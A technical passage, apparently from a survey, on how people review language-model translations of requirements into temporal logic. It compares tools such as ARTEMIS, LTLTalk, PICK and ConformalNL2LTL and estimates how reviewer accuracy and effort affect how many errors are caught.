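Handling candidates one pair at a time is easy with five but not with hundreds. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues designed ARTEMIS for sets of hundreds (*Automating Requirements Formalization*, 2026). One of their examples is an aviation requirement that exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" under certain conditions. ARTEMIS handles it in four steps.

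1. A language model splits the requirement into fragments and translates each one into several phrases of structured English. "Exceeding sensor limits" becomes "upon limit", which applies when the limit is first exceeded, or "whenever limit", which applies every time. The fragment about the pullup has nine candidate phrases, including "immediately", "at next point" and "eventually".
2. The user confirms that the fragments together keep all the information in the requirement.
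3. Software derives a small formula for each candidate phrase. A trace for the pullup fragment then shows only whether the pullup is on or off at each step.
4. For each fragment, software looks for the trace that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, and the user accepts or rejects it. This repeats until no trace separates the candidates that are left.

For each trace, the software counts how many candidates allow it and how many forbid it, then picks the trace with the most even split. If every answer eliminates half the candidates, the number of answers needed for n candidates grows as log₂ n. Comparing the nine pullup phrases in pairs can take eight answers, while halving takes three in the paper's example.

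Judging fragments instead of complete formulas makes each trace simpler, because the trace shows fewer variables, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions any further. Three fragments with eight candidates each make 512 complete formulas, and ideal halving takes nine answers either way.

Traces can split some sets of candidates evenly, but not others. Suppose eight candidates require a light to come on within 1 step, within 2 steps, and so on up to 8. A trace in which the light first comes on at step 5 separates the first four candidates from the other four. Later traces can keep halving the remaining group, so three answers always suffice. If the candidates instead require the light to first come on at exactly step 1, exactly step 2, and so on, any trace fits at most one of them. Each rejection then eliminates only one candidate, so the user may need to give seven answers.

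Mendoza and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that, as n grows, nearly all possible sets of candidates can be split almost evenly. Their proof gives every combination of verdicts equal weight, as if the candidates were unrelated. But candidates for the same sentence are closely related, so the test results are better evidence than the proof.

### ARTEMIS against LTLTalk

The test used 218 requirements for ventilators, aircraft, robots and other systems, and gave both methods the same candidates for each one.

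| | LTLTalk | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Most traces for any requirement | 93 | 11 |
| Average steps per trace | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Average time to generate traces | 7 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Longest time to generate traces | 4.6 minutes | 41 minutes |

On average, ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces than LTLTalk. This saving is modest because halving the candidates hardly matters when there are only a few. For requirements with more than ten candidates, ARTEMIS needed 2.52 times fewer traces, and the largest saving on a single requirement was 10.83 times. Its traces also had 1.4 times fewer variables, averaging 3.33 per trace.

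Halving also helped little in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, which used another simulated user. Its learner considered up to 5.1 million formulas. When any sequence of events was possible, it needed an average of 6.2 more traces after ten random ones to identify a formula. Choosing traces that split the candidates evenly reduced the total by at most 3%. The ten random traces had probably eliminated most of the wrong formulas already, and a trace that separates two formulas usually eliminates many others.

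When the learner used only runs that were possible in a given environment, such as a taxi simulation, it needed 2.5 extra traces. Some formulas are equivalent on those runs. For example, a taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up, so "deliver" and "pick up, then deliver" allow the same possible runs. If the description of the environment is right, the reviewer doesn't need to choose between them.

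No person answered the questions in the ARTEMIS test either. A program accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula, so every answer was correct. The figures of 11 and 93 are numbers of questions, and the test doesn't measure how long people would take to answer them or how often they would be wrong.

Mendoza and colleagues also treat the user's check of the fragments as negligible work. That is plausible for the time it takes, since every requirement had fewer than four fragments, each copied from the original text, but less plausible for accuracy. In one of their examples of a bad split, the fragments leave out the condition that the pilot is not in control. If the user misses the omission, no candidate or trace will include that condition, so the later questions can't reveal the mistake.

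### When no candidate is right

A distinguishing trace satisfies at least one candidate and violates at least one other, so at least one candidate remains whatever the reviewer answers. A tool that shows the reviewer only distinguishing traces and eliminates every candidate inconsistent with an answer will therefore always return a formula, even when all the candidates are wrong.

The kitchen example shows how this can happen even when the reviewer makes no mistakes. Suppose the speaker meant the literal rule about entering, G((¬k ∧ X k) → X d), which is not among the four candidates. The reviewer rejects t₃ because the robot enters when the floor is wet, and accepts t₂ because the robot was in the kitchen from the start and never entered. Only C remains, but it permits some traces in which the robot enters on a wet floor.

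LTLTalk failed in this way on "get one item from (1,2) and one from (3,1)". Even when its size limit allowed the right formula, it returned one that requires the robot to pick up the items in that order. The user's example had to show some order, so a formula requiring that order fitted it too. A second example solved the problem. LTLTalk also generalises each formula into a rule for understanding similar commands, so a mistake can spread, although users can later vote the rule down.

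For 31 of the 218 requirements in the ARTEMIS test (14.22%), Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no acceptable formula within 1,000 candidates. The researchers added the experts' formulas to every candidate set before counting traces, so every set contained a correct formula. In real use, a reviewer of one of those 31 requirements would answer every question and still end up with a wrong formula.

The true rate for a particular reviewer may be higher than 14%. Experts had listed up to 64 acceptable readings of a single requirement, and the model succeeded if it produced any of them, but the reviewer may have meant a different one. The researchers also stopped generating candidates as soon as an acceptable one appeared, but a tool in real use can't detect when that happens.

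Better translation leaves fewer requirements without an acceptable candidate. With Gemini and ten candidates per requirement, ARTEMIS produced an acceptable formula 1.57 times as often as the best competing method. With GPT-4.1, it did so 1.43 times as often. Both models are old, so a current one should miss fewer requirements.

A simple precaution is to keep testing the last candidate. For C, the tool could show the reviewer {}, {k}, {d}, {}, …, in which the robot enters from outside while the floor is wet. C allows this run, but the reviewer would reject it. The tool should choose the extra traces carefully, because random ones may miss the mistake. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications*, a version of the learner that stopped too early returned 135 wrong formulas for tasks in simulated environments. Sixty random runs per formula exposed 3 of them, and 300 runs exposed 21.

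Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built this precaution into a tool called PICK. It works with LTL, rules for who may access data, and regular expressions, which are patterns that describe text. PICK shows two examples at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each one. PICK selects a candidate only if the user has accepted examples that the candidate allows, so it keeps testing even when only one candidate remains. If that candidate also fails, PICK selects nothing and the user has to reword the request.

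In one task, participants needed a regular expression for valid dates, and none of the four candidates was right. Of those who chose directly from the list, 26% rejected all four. With PICK, 70% did so when they could see the candidates and 66% when they couldn't. About a third of PICK users still didn't reject all four.

### When an answer is wrong

LTLTalk and ARTEMIS eliminate every candidate formula that disagrees with an answer, so a single wrong answer eliminates the right formula. If answers are independent, the chance that the right formula survives is the accuracy of one answer raised to the power of the number of questions.

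| Number of answers | Each 90% accurate | Each 95% accurate | Each 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 11 | 31% | 57% | 90% |
| 93 | less than 0.01% | 0.8% | 39% |

A person can answer eleven questions, but at 90% accuracy per answer, they would reach the right formula less than a third of the time. At the same accuracy, they would almost certainly make a mistake in the 93 questions the table lists for LTLTalk, which is a better reason to prefer ARTEMIS than the time it saves.

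A larger set of candidates is more likely to include the right formula, but the reviewer has to answer more questions to choose from it. Based on the ARTEMIS test, a set of 1,000 candidates includes the right formula up to 86% of the time, and narrowing it to one takes ten answers if each answer halves the set. If the reviewer answers each question with 90% accuracy, they end up with the right formula about 30% of the time. A set of four candidates takes two answers and would match that result if it included the right formula only 37% of the time. With 99% accuracy, the set of four would have to include it 79% of the time to match the larger set.

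The best model in Newcomb and Ochoa's study was right 83% of the time on a single attempt. Their requirements were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few good candidates are usually better than hundreds. Prasad and colleagues also recommend about four.

It isn't known how accurately people would judge ARTEMIS's traces, but the experiments with PICK suggest that assuming 90% accuracy isn't too pessimistic. In the three regular-expression tasks that had a right candidate, between 58% and 84% of people using PICK ended with it, compared with between 22% and 62% of those who chose directly from the list. PICK was clearly better on one task, better on another only when it hid the candidates, and not significantly better on the third. Each group had 50 people, and those using PICK judged short strings of text, which should be at least as easy as judging traces.

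For LTL, Prasad and colleagues report that novices using PICK matched people with training in the field. This is encouraging because the novices needed to know only some programming and basic logic. But matching trained people is a modest standard. When the Brown group tested researchers who knew LTL, 28% of the formulas the researchers wrote were wrong.

### Asking again

PICK allows for mistakes by eliminating a candidate only after two answers have counted against it. In early trials, one answer was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate. The two-answer rule reduced the share who did so by an average of 27%.

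In the kitchen example, a two-answer rule would mean showing t₃ twice and then t₁ or t₂ twice, with an extra question if the answers conflict. This takes four or five answers instead of two. If each answer is 90% accurate and the mistakes are independent, the chance of choosing the right candidate rises from 81% to 93%.

Mistakes may not be independent, however. Repeating a question will probably correct a wrong click, but a reviewer who misunderstood the trace will probably misunderstand it again. A different trace doesn't necessarily help, because in every run that A and B allow and C and D forbid, the floor dries, then gets wet again and stays wet, and the robot is in the kitchen afterwards. A reviewer who doesn't notice the second wet spell in one of these runs may well miss it in the next. Showing the run as an animation or describing it in a sentence might help more than repeating it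 in the same notation.

PICK also lists all the earlier answers and lets the user change them. It keeps scoring candidates after eliminating them, so a corrected answer can bring one back. If the user rewords the request, PICK applies the earlier answers to the new candidates. This works because the answers describe acceptable behaviour and don't depend on how any formula is written.

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to ask for hints in English, such as "every pickup must lead to a delivery". In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications*, correct hints reduced the number of traces by at most 16%. But when the learner used wrong hints to exclude formulas, it identified the right formula in only 54% to 74% of runs, compared with 100% without hints. Wrong hints did no harm when the learner used them only to decide which formulas to compare first. A tool should likewise use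 a language model's confidence scores to decide which candidates to test first, but not to discard the others.

### When the reviewer isn't sure

In LTLTalk and ARTEMIS, the user accepts or rejects each run. PICK adds an "Unsure" button, which participants used. Clicking it leaves the scores unchanged and moves on to other examples.

Someone who was thinking only of this morning's mopping could reasonably be unsure about t₃. If that person then accepts t₁ and rejects t₂, B and D remain. The tool has identified what the instruction does not specify. Forcing an answer would have hidden this gap, because a guess would have been treated as a rule.

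The next step depends on why the reviewer is unsure. If either behaviour is fine, the tool can use either formula. If the reviewer can't follow the trace, the tool should show the run in another way. If the decision belongs to someone else, such as whoever is responsible for safety in the building, the tool should send them the question and the trace. Until someone decides, the stricter formula, D, is the safer choice.

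## How much review work does a formal intermediate save?

A reviewer can check a restricted English sentence, a list of pieces or a few traces instead of the formula. Papers that propose such an intermediate usually report that it saves effort, but they use "effort" to mean several different things, and most of the figures are counts.

| Measure | Example | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
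| Items inspected | At most 11 traces per requirement in ARTEMIS | Count with a simulated user |
| Amount to read | 3.33 variables per trace in ARTEMIS | Count |
| Corrections | 18 formulas and 11 splits for one bus component in SynthTL | Count with a simulated user |
| Time | About twice as long for people who drew trajectories first, in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues | Timings of participants |
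| Expertise | Familiarity with formal methods, in the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues | Participants' ratings of themselves |

The number of items to review is a poor guide to review time until someone measures how long each item takes. Reviewing eleven traces takes under two minutes at ten seconds each, but 22 minutes at two minutes each.

*Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs*, by Meng, Lorch and colleagues at GE Aerospace, describes a tool that lets engineers work only in English but adds other work. The engineer first discusses each requirement with a chatbot to make it clearer, and somebody has to supply a list of the system's terms. For a case study of 19 landing-gear requirements, the team reworded them by hand and used 47 terms. The tool then translated nine perfectly, eight with a small error and two wrongly. All ten faulty translations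 involved durations.

Meng and colleagues argue that the tool still saves time, but give no timings. They also point out that the person who ran the study knew LTL, and that other users would be less aware of which wordings the model can translate.

### What is the saving compared with?

An expert can write a formula by hand instead of reviewing generated ones. Mendoza and colleagues, who built ARTEMIS, admit that using a model might not save any work over this, because the expert considers only the plausible readings of a requirement, while a model adds wrong ones that somebody has to eliminate. They argue that ARTEMIS still saves work because each question roughly halves the number of candidates, whereas the expert's work grows in proportion to the number of plausible readings.

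The ARTEMIS test set gives reason to doubt that the method saves review work. Experts looked for as many reasonable readings as possible, but found only one for some requirements. Choosing between two candidates already takes one question. Choosing among 1,000 takes about ten, so a requirement with that many candidates would need more than ten plausible readings before ARTEMIS saved any work. The argument also assumes that judging a trace takes as much work as considering a reading, and the paper reports no timings for either.

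Reviewers can also read the whole formula, which Mendoza and colleagues say can be as hard as writing it. The Brown group's data suggest that reading is somewhat easier, since researchers who knew LTL were wrong about half as often when paraphrasing formulas as when writing them. A study of Python assertions by Kaufman and colleagues offers a rough guide to review time. In that study, an accurate English comment raised the average time per assertion from 94 to 115 seconds. An English version of a formula therefore probably saves time only if people read it instead of the formula, and then they depend on the translation being accurate.

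A robot's user could also skip the formula and review the plan. In *ConformalNL2LTL*, Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their translator with CMAS, a planner that turns English directly into a sequence of actions. On 182 tasks, CMAS produced a successful plan 88% of the time. A version of the translator that never asks for help produced a correct formula 87.4% of the time, so translating to a formula did not by itself improve accuracy.

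That study did not measure how long people took to review plans or formulas. A plan describes a single run, so it should be quicker to review than a formula, but the robot needs a new plan whenever its circumstances change. If a plan takes one minute to review and a formula takes ten, reviewing the formula saves time from the eleventh plan onwards. It might well save time for a standing rule about wet floors, but not for a single errand.

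### Reading structured English

NASA's FRETish is designed to replace the formula altogether. A FRETish sentence has up to six fields, and an algorithm turns each combination of choices into a fixed LTL formula. The example below is a translation of the autopilot requirement from Mendoza and colleagues, with the component written out. An exclamation mark means "not".

| Field | What it specifies | Example |
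|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the requirement applies | while !standby & support & !fail |
| Condition | What triggers it | upon limit |
| Component | Which part of the system must comply | the autopilot |
| Shall | That this is an obligation | shall |
| Timing | When the response must happen | at the next point |
| Response | What must then be true | pullup |

A requirement in the intermediate language needs only a component, the word "shall" and a response. The reviewer checks a few choices from short menus and doesn't have to work out how nested operators combine. Because the translation is fixed, it also can't silently correct mistakes, as a language model can when it describes a formula.

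The reviewer still has to know what each choice means, because two choices can sound almost the same in everyday English. In the kitchen instruction, k means the robot is in the kitchen and d means the floor is dry. "Whenever !d, the robot shall immediately satisfy !k" matches candidate D, which keeps the robot out at every step when the floor is wet. Replacing "whenever" with "upon" restricts the robot only at the step when the floor becomes wet, so it may walk in one step later.

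The autopilot example is similarly easy to misread. The original requirement says that the system shall "latch" a pullup, which suggests that the pullup stays on, but "at the next point" requires the pullup for only one step. A reader who thinks of a pullup as a lasting manoeuvre could easily miss the difference. A reader also has to know what a missing optional field means.

The ARTEMIS test shows that language models benefit from structured English. ARTEMIS's translations were more accurate than those of every other system tested, including one that chose from the same templates written in LTL. But the test had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether people understand the fields correctly. Czepa and Zdun's finding that named patterns are easier to understand than LTL is encouraging, since FRETish also gives people whole patterns to choose from. A direct test would show people pairs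 of sentences, such as one with "upon" and one with "whenever", and ask which traces each allows.

Structured English can't express every requirement. Mendoza and colleagues cite earlier work in which a limited set of patterns covered over 90% of requirements. For the rest, someone has to extend the grammar or write the formula directly.

### An intermediate language that follows the formula

*VERIFY* (Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah, 2026) describes a dataset of more than 200,000 entries, each with an LTL formula, an ordinary English description and a version in the paper's Intermediate Technical Language (ITL). To produce the ITL, a program walks through the formula's syntax tree and replaces each operator with a keyword, so G(system_ready → (check_a U check_b)) becomes "Always(IF system_ready THEN (check_a Until check_b))". Another program turns the ITL back into LTL, and Spot checks that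 the result is equivalent to the original.

They also prove that every formula in their part of LTL has an ITL version, but the proof doesn't show that people will understand that version. ITL removes the symbols but keeps the nesting, much like the English format in the capture-the-flag experiment, which didn't make people significantly more accurate. Readers also have to remember that "Until" requires check_b to happen eventually.

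Quansah and colleagues found that models wrote English descriptions closer to the reference descriptions when they worked from ITL instead of LTL. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, a small model's score rose from 0.67 to 0.89 and a larger model's from 0.91 to 0.94.

The researchers checked 10,000 entries in the dataset themselves and found errors in fewer than 1%. They don't report how long this took, but at 94 seconds per entry it would be about 260 hours. The formulas contain 9.6 temporal operators on average and the English descriptions 55 words, so careful checking could take much longer. A language model checked 18% of the dataset and judged over 97% of those entries correct, so it may have found errors up to three times as often as the researchers did. The model may have marked correct entries as wrong, or the researchers may have missed some errors.

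The landing-gear study shows how an expert can overlook a mistake even when the structure is clear. One requirement says that in normal mode, the valves that move the gear may operate only when all three doors are open. For the valve that extends the gear, the researchers' own reference formula has the form

G(¬extend U (normal ∧ open)).

This formula forbids extending the gear whenever normal mode is off, although the requirement doesn't cover that case. With the standard meaning of U, it also requires the doors to be open in normal mode infinitely often. The tool produced the same formula, and the researchers scored it as perfect.

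Their safeguard against misleading back-translations is to translate the formula into bracketed English using fixed rules. Here the result would be roughly "(the extension valve is off) until ((normal mode is on) and (the doors are open))", which is faithful to the formula and sounds sensible. FRETish would probably have helped more, because "while normal" in the scope field shows that the rule applies only in normal mode.

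### Asking a person only about doubtful steps

A tool can also save work by choosing what people see, most simply by flagging visible problems. When requirements conflict, the tool by Andresel and colleagues picks out a smaller group that can't all be met, so the engineer knows where to start. It doesn't flag a wrong formula that conflicts with nothing else.

ConformalNL2LTL looks for uncertainty in the translation itself. It builds the formula one symbol at a time:

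1. It asks a language model for the next symbol ten times and counts how often each valid answer appears, treating synonyms such as "box" and "package" as the same.
2. It keeps every answer whose frequency reaches a threshold. If only one remains, the tool adds it to the formula.
3. If several remain, a second model goes through the same process, and the tool keeps the answers that both models support.
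4. If several still remain, the user chooses one. If the right answer is missing, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to decide how cautious a system should be. Sundarsingh and colleagues used 200 such tasks. For each one, they found the lowest frequency that either model gave to a correct symbol at any step, and subtracted it from 1 to get a score. For a 95% target, the method takes the 191st-smallest score. The resulting threshold keeps all the correct symbols in at least 191 of the 200 tasks.

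The finished formula is guaranteed to be right at least 95% of the time, provided that new tasks come from the same source as the 200 examples and the user always chooses the right answer when it is on the list. Whoever prepared the examples decided what counts as right. For example, one instruction tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while" delivering a pass. The researchers let the delivery start at any time, and they count a formula as wrong if it makes the delivery wait until the robot reaches the street. They acknowledge that a user who reads such sentences differently could weaken the guarantee.

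The next table shows how many formulas were correct and how many needed the user's input at least once. The unfamiliar tasks, such as relaying messages, differed in kind from the 200 examples.

| Target | With second model | Without second model | Unfamiliar tasks, with second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% correct, 0% needed user | 95.3% correct, 30% needed user | 79.5% correct, 3.5% needed user |
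| 97% | 96.8% correct, 2.5% needed user | 97.0% correct, 36% needed user | 80.5% correct, 4% needed user |
| 99% | 99.2% correct, 4% needed user | 98.2% correct, 36.5% needed user | 84.5% correct, 6% needed user |

The second model replaces most of the human work. Sampling more answers also reduces it. Without the second model, cutting the number of answers from ten to five raised the share of formulas that needed the user from 30% to 58%. The paper's decimals are less certain than they look, because it reports an average of 94.44%, which ten rounds of 20 test tasks can't produce.

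The last column is the most worrying because failures at the 99% target rose from under 1% to 15.5% on unfamiliar tasks, while the share of formulas that needed the user rose only from 4% to 6%. Most of the models' errors came with low uncertainty, so a user who received few questions would have no sign that failures had increased.

The paper describes no participants, and some of the questions would be hard to answer. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the first model wrote F(m ∧ photo) ∧ G m, which requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. The correct formula is F(m ∧ photo ∧ G m). A user would have to choose between a closing bracket and "∧" where the two formulas first differ, with the rest of the formula still unwritten, and few people could do that without knowing LTL.

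The guarantee also fails if users make mistakes. If they answered correctly for only 80% of the formulas that needed their input, the success rate at the 99% target would fall by up to about 1 percentage point with the second model and 7 without it.

### Withholding doubtful formulas

*SCP-NL2TL* leaves the translator unchanged and decides whether to accept each finished formula. It first sets aside instructions that look unlike its reference examples. It then gives every other formula a doubt score based equally on how badly the back-translation matches the instruction and how much five repeated translations disagree, counting equivalent formulas as the same.

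Each part of the combined score catches some errors that the other misses. For GPT-5.2's STL formulas, the combined score ranked a wrong formula as more doubtful than a right one 71% of the time, compared with 63% for back-translation alone.

The tool accepts formulas up to a threshold and abstains on the rest. To set the threshold, it takes n translations with known answers and chooses the highest value that satisfies

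(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the risk the user will tolerate. With 200 examples and α = 10%, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong formulas. If new instructions resemble the examples, the chance that a formula is both wrong and accepted is then at most 10%.

That 10% is a share of all instructions, including those on which the tool abstains, so the guarantee does not mean that 90% of accepted formulas are right. On STL, where about 47% of GPT-5.2's formulas were wrong, the tool accepted 34.7% of the formulas. If wrong acceptances reached the 10% limit, about 10 of every 35 accepted formulas, or 29%, would be wrong.

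The amount of review left for people depends mainly on the translator. On STL, a reviewer would receive 65 of every 100 formulas, and more than a third of those would be right. On the hardest instructions in a spatial logic, a specially trained model got 30.9% wrong. The tool withheld about 23% of the model's formulas, and the published rates imply that nearly all of these were wrong. On LTL, where at least half of GPT-5.2's formulas were wrong, the tool couldn't meet the 10% limit with a single threshold for all difficulty levels, so it withheld everything.

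The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of examples. In a test that kept each threshold fixed, the risk exceeded the 10% limit at two of the three difficulty levels, reaching 12.5% and 13.7%, even when the new instructions matched the examples in difficulty.

Someone has to prepare examples with correct formulas for both tools. If preparing an example takes as long as reviewing a formula, and a person then has to review only 4 formulas in every 100, the time saved would match the time spent preparing the 200 examples after about 208 formulas. A new kind of task would need new examples.

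### Errors caught against effort

Suppose that 5 of 100 formulas are wrong, and that a reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. The reviewer accepts 2.5 wrong formulas and 85.5 correct ones, and rejects 9.5 correct ones. The share of wrong formulas falls from 5% before review to 2.8% among those accepted.

In general, if a share e of the formulas is wrong and the reviewer rejects a share c of the wrong ones and r of the right ones, the share of errors among accepted formulas is

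e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)].

The next table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the translator. The times assume 94 seconds per formula, as for the Python assertions.

| Wrong before review | Wrong among accepted | Needless rejections per error caught | Review time per error caught | Share of rejected formulas that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.2% | 0.8 | 16 minutes | 56% |
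| 5% | 2.8% | 3.8 | 63 minutes | 21% |
| 1% | 0.56% | 20 | 5.2 hours | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.056% | 200 | 52 hours | 0.5% |

Review roughly halves the error rate in every row, but each error takes longer to find as errors become rarer. Spending fifty-two hours to catch a mistake may be worthwhile for an aircraft's requirements, but hardly for a vacuum cleaner's. Review probably works less well in the lower rows than the table shows, since a reviewer who almost never sees an error may stop looking carefully.

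The last column matters because somebody has to replace the rejected formulas. With a 5% error rate, the reviewer rejects 12 formulas, of which only 2.5 are wrong. If people rewrite all 12 by hand and get 28% of them wrong, as the researchers surveyed by the Brown group did, 3.4 of the new formulas will be wrong. Adding the 2.5 that the reviewer missed gives 5.9 wrong formulas, more than the 5 before the review.

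The survey questions were tricky, and someone reviewing a nearly correct formula should do better. But review reduces total errors only if the share of wrong rewrites is lower than the figure in the last column. At a 1% error rate, reviewers would have to get more than 95% of their rewrites right. They should therefore find a specific trace on which a formula gives the wrong verdict before replacing it.

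Selective review can improve these figures. Suppose a tool sends the reviewer only the 20 most doubtful of the 100 formulas, and these include four of the five wrong ones. The same reviewer catches two of the four and rejects 1.6 correct formulas on average. Errors among accepted formulas fall to 3.1%, nearly as low as with full review, although the reviewer reads only a fifth as many formulas. More than half of the rejected formulas are wrong, so rewriting them is much less likely to do harm.

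The saving depends on how well the tool recognises doubtful formulas, and it can miss errors that a model makes consistently. In the example, one wrong formula remains among the 80 that nobody reads. Checking a random sample of unread formulas would show whether the tool is missing more errors than expected, but it is slow work. At one error in 80, a reviewer who catches half of the errors would have to read about 480 formulas for a 95% chance of finding one.
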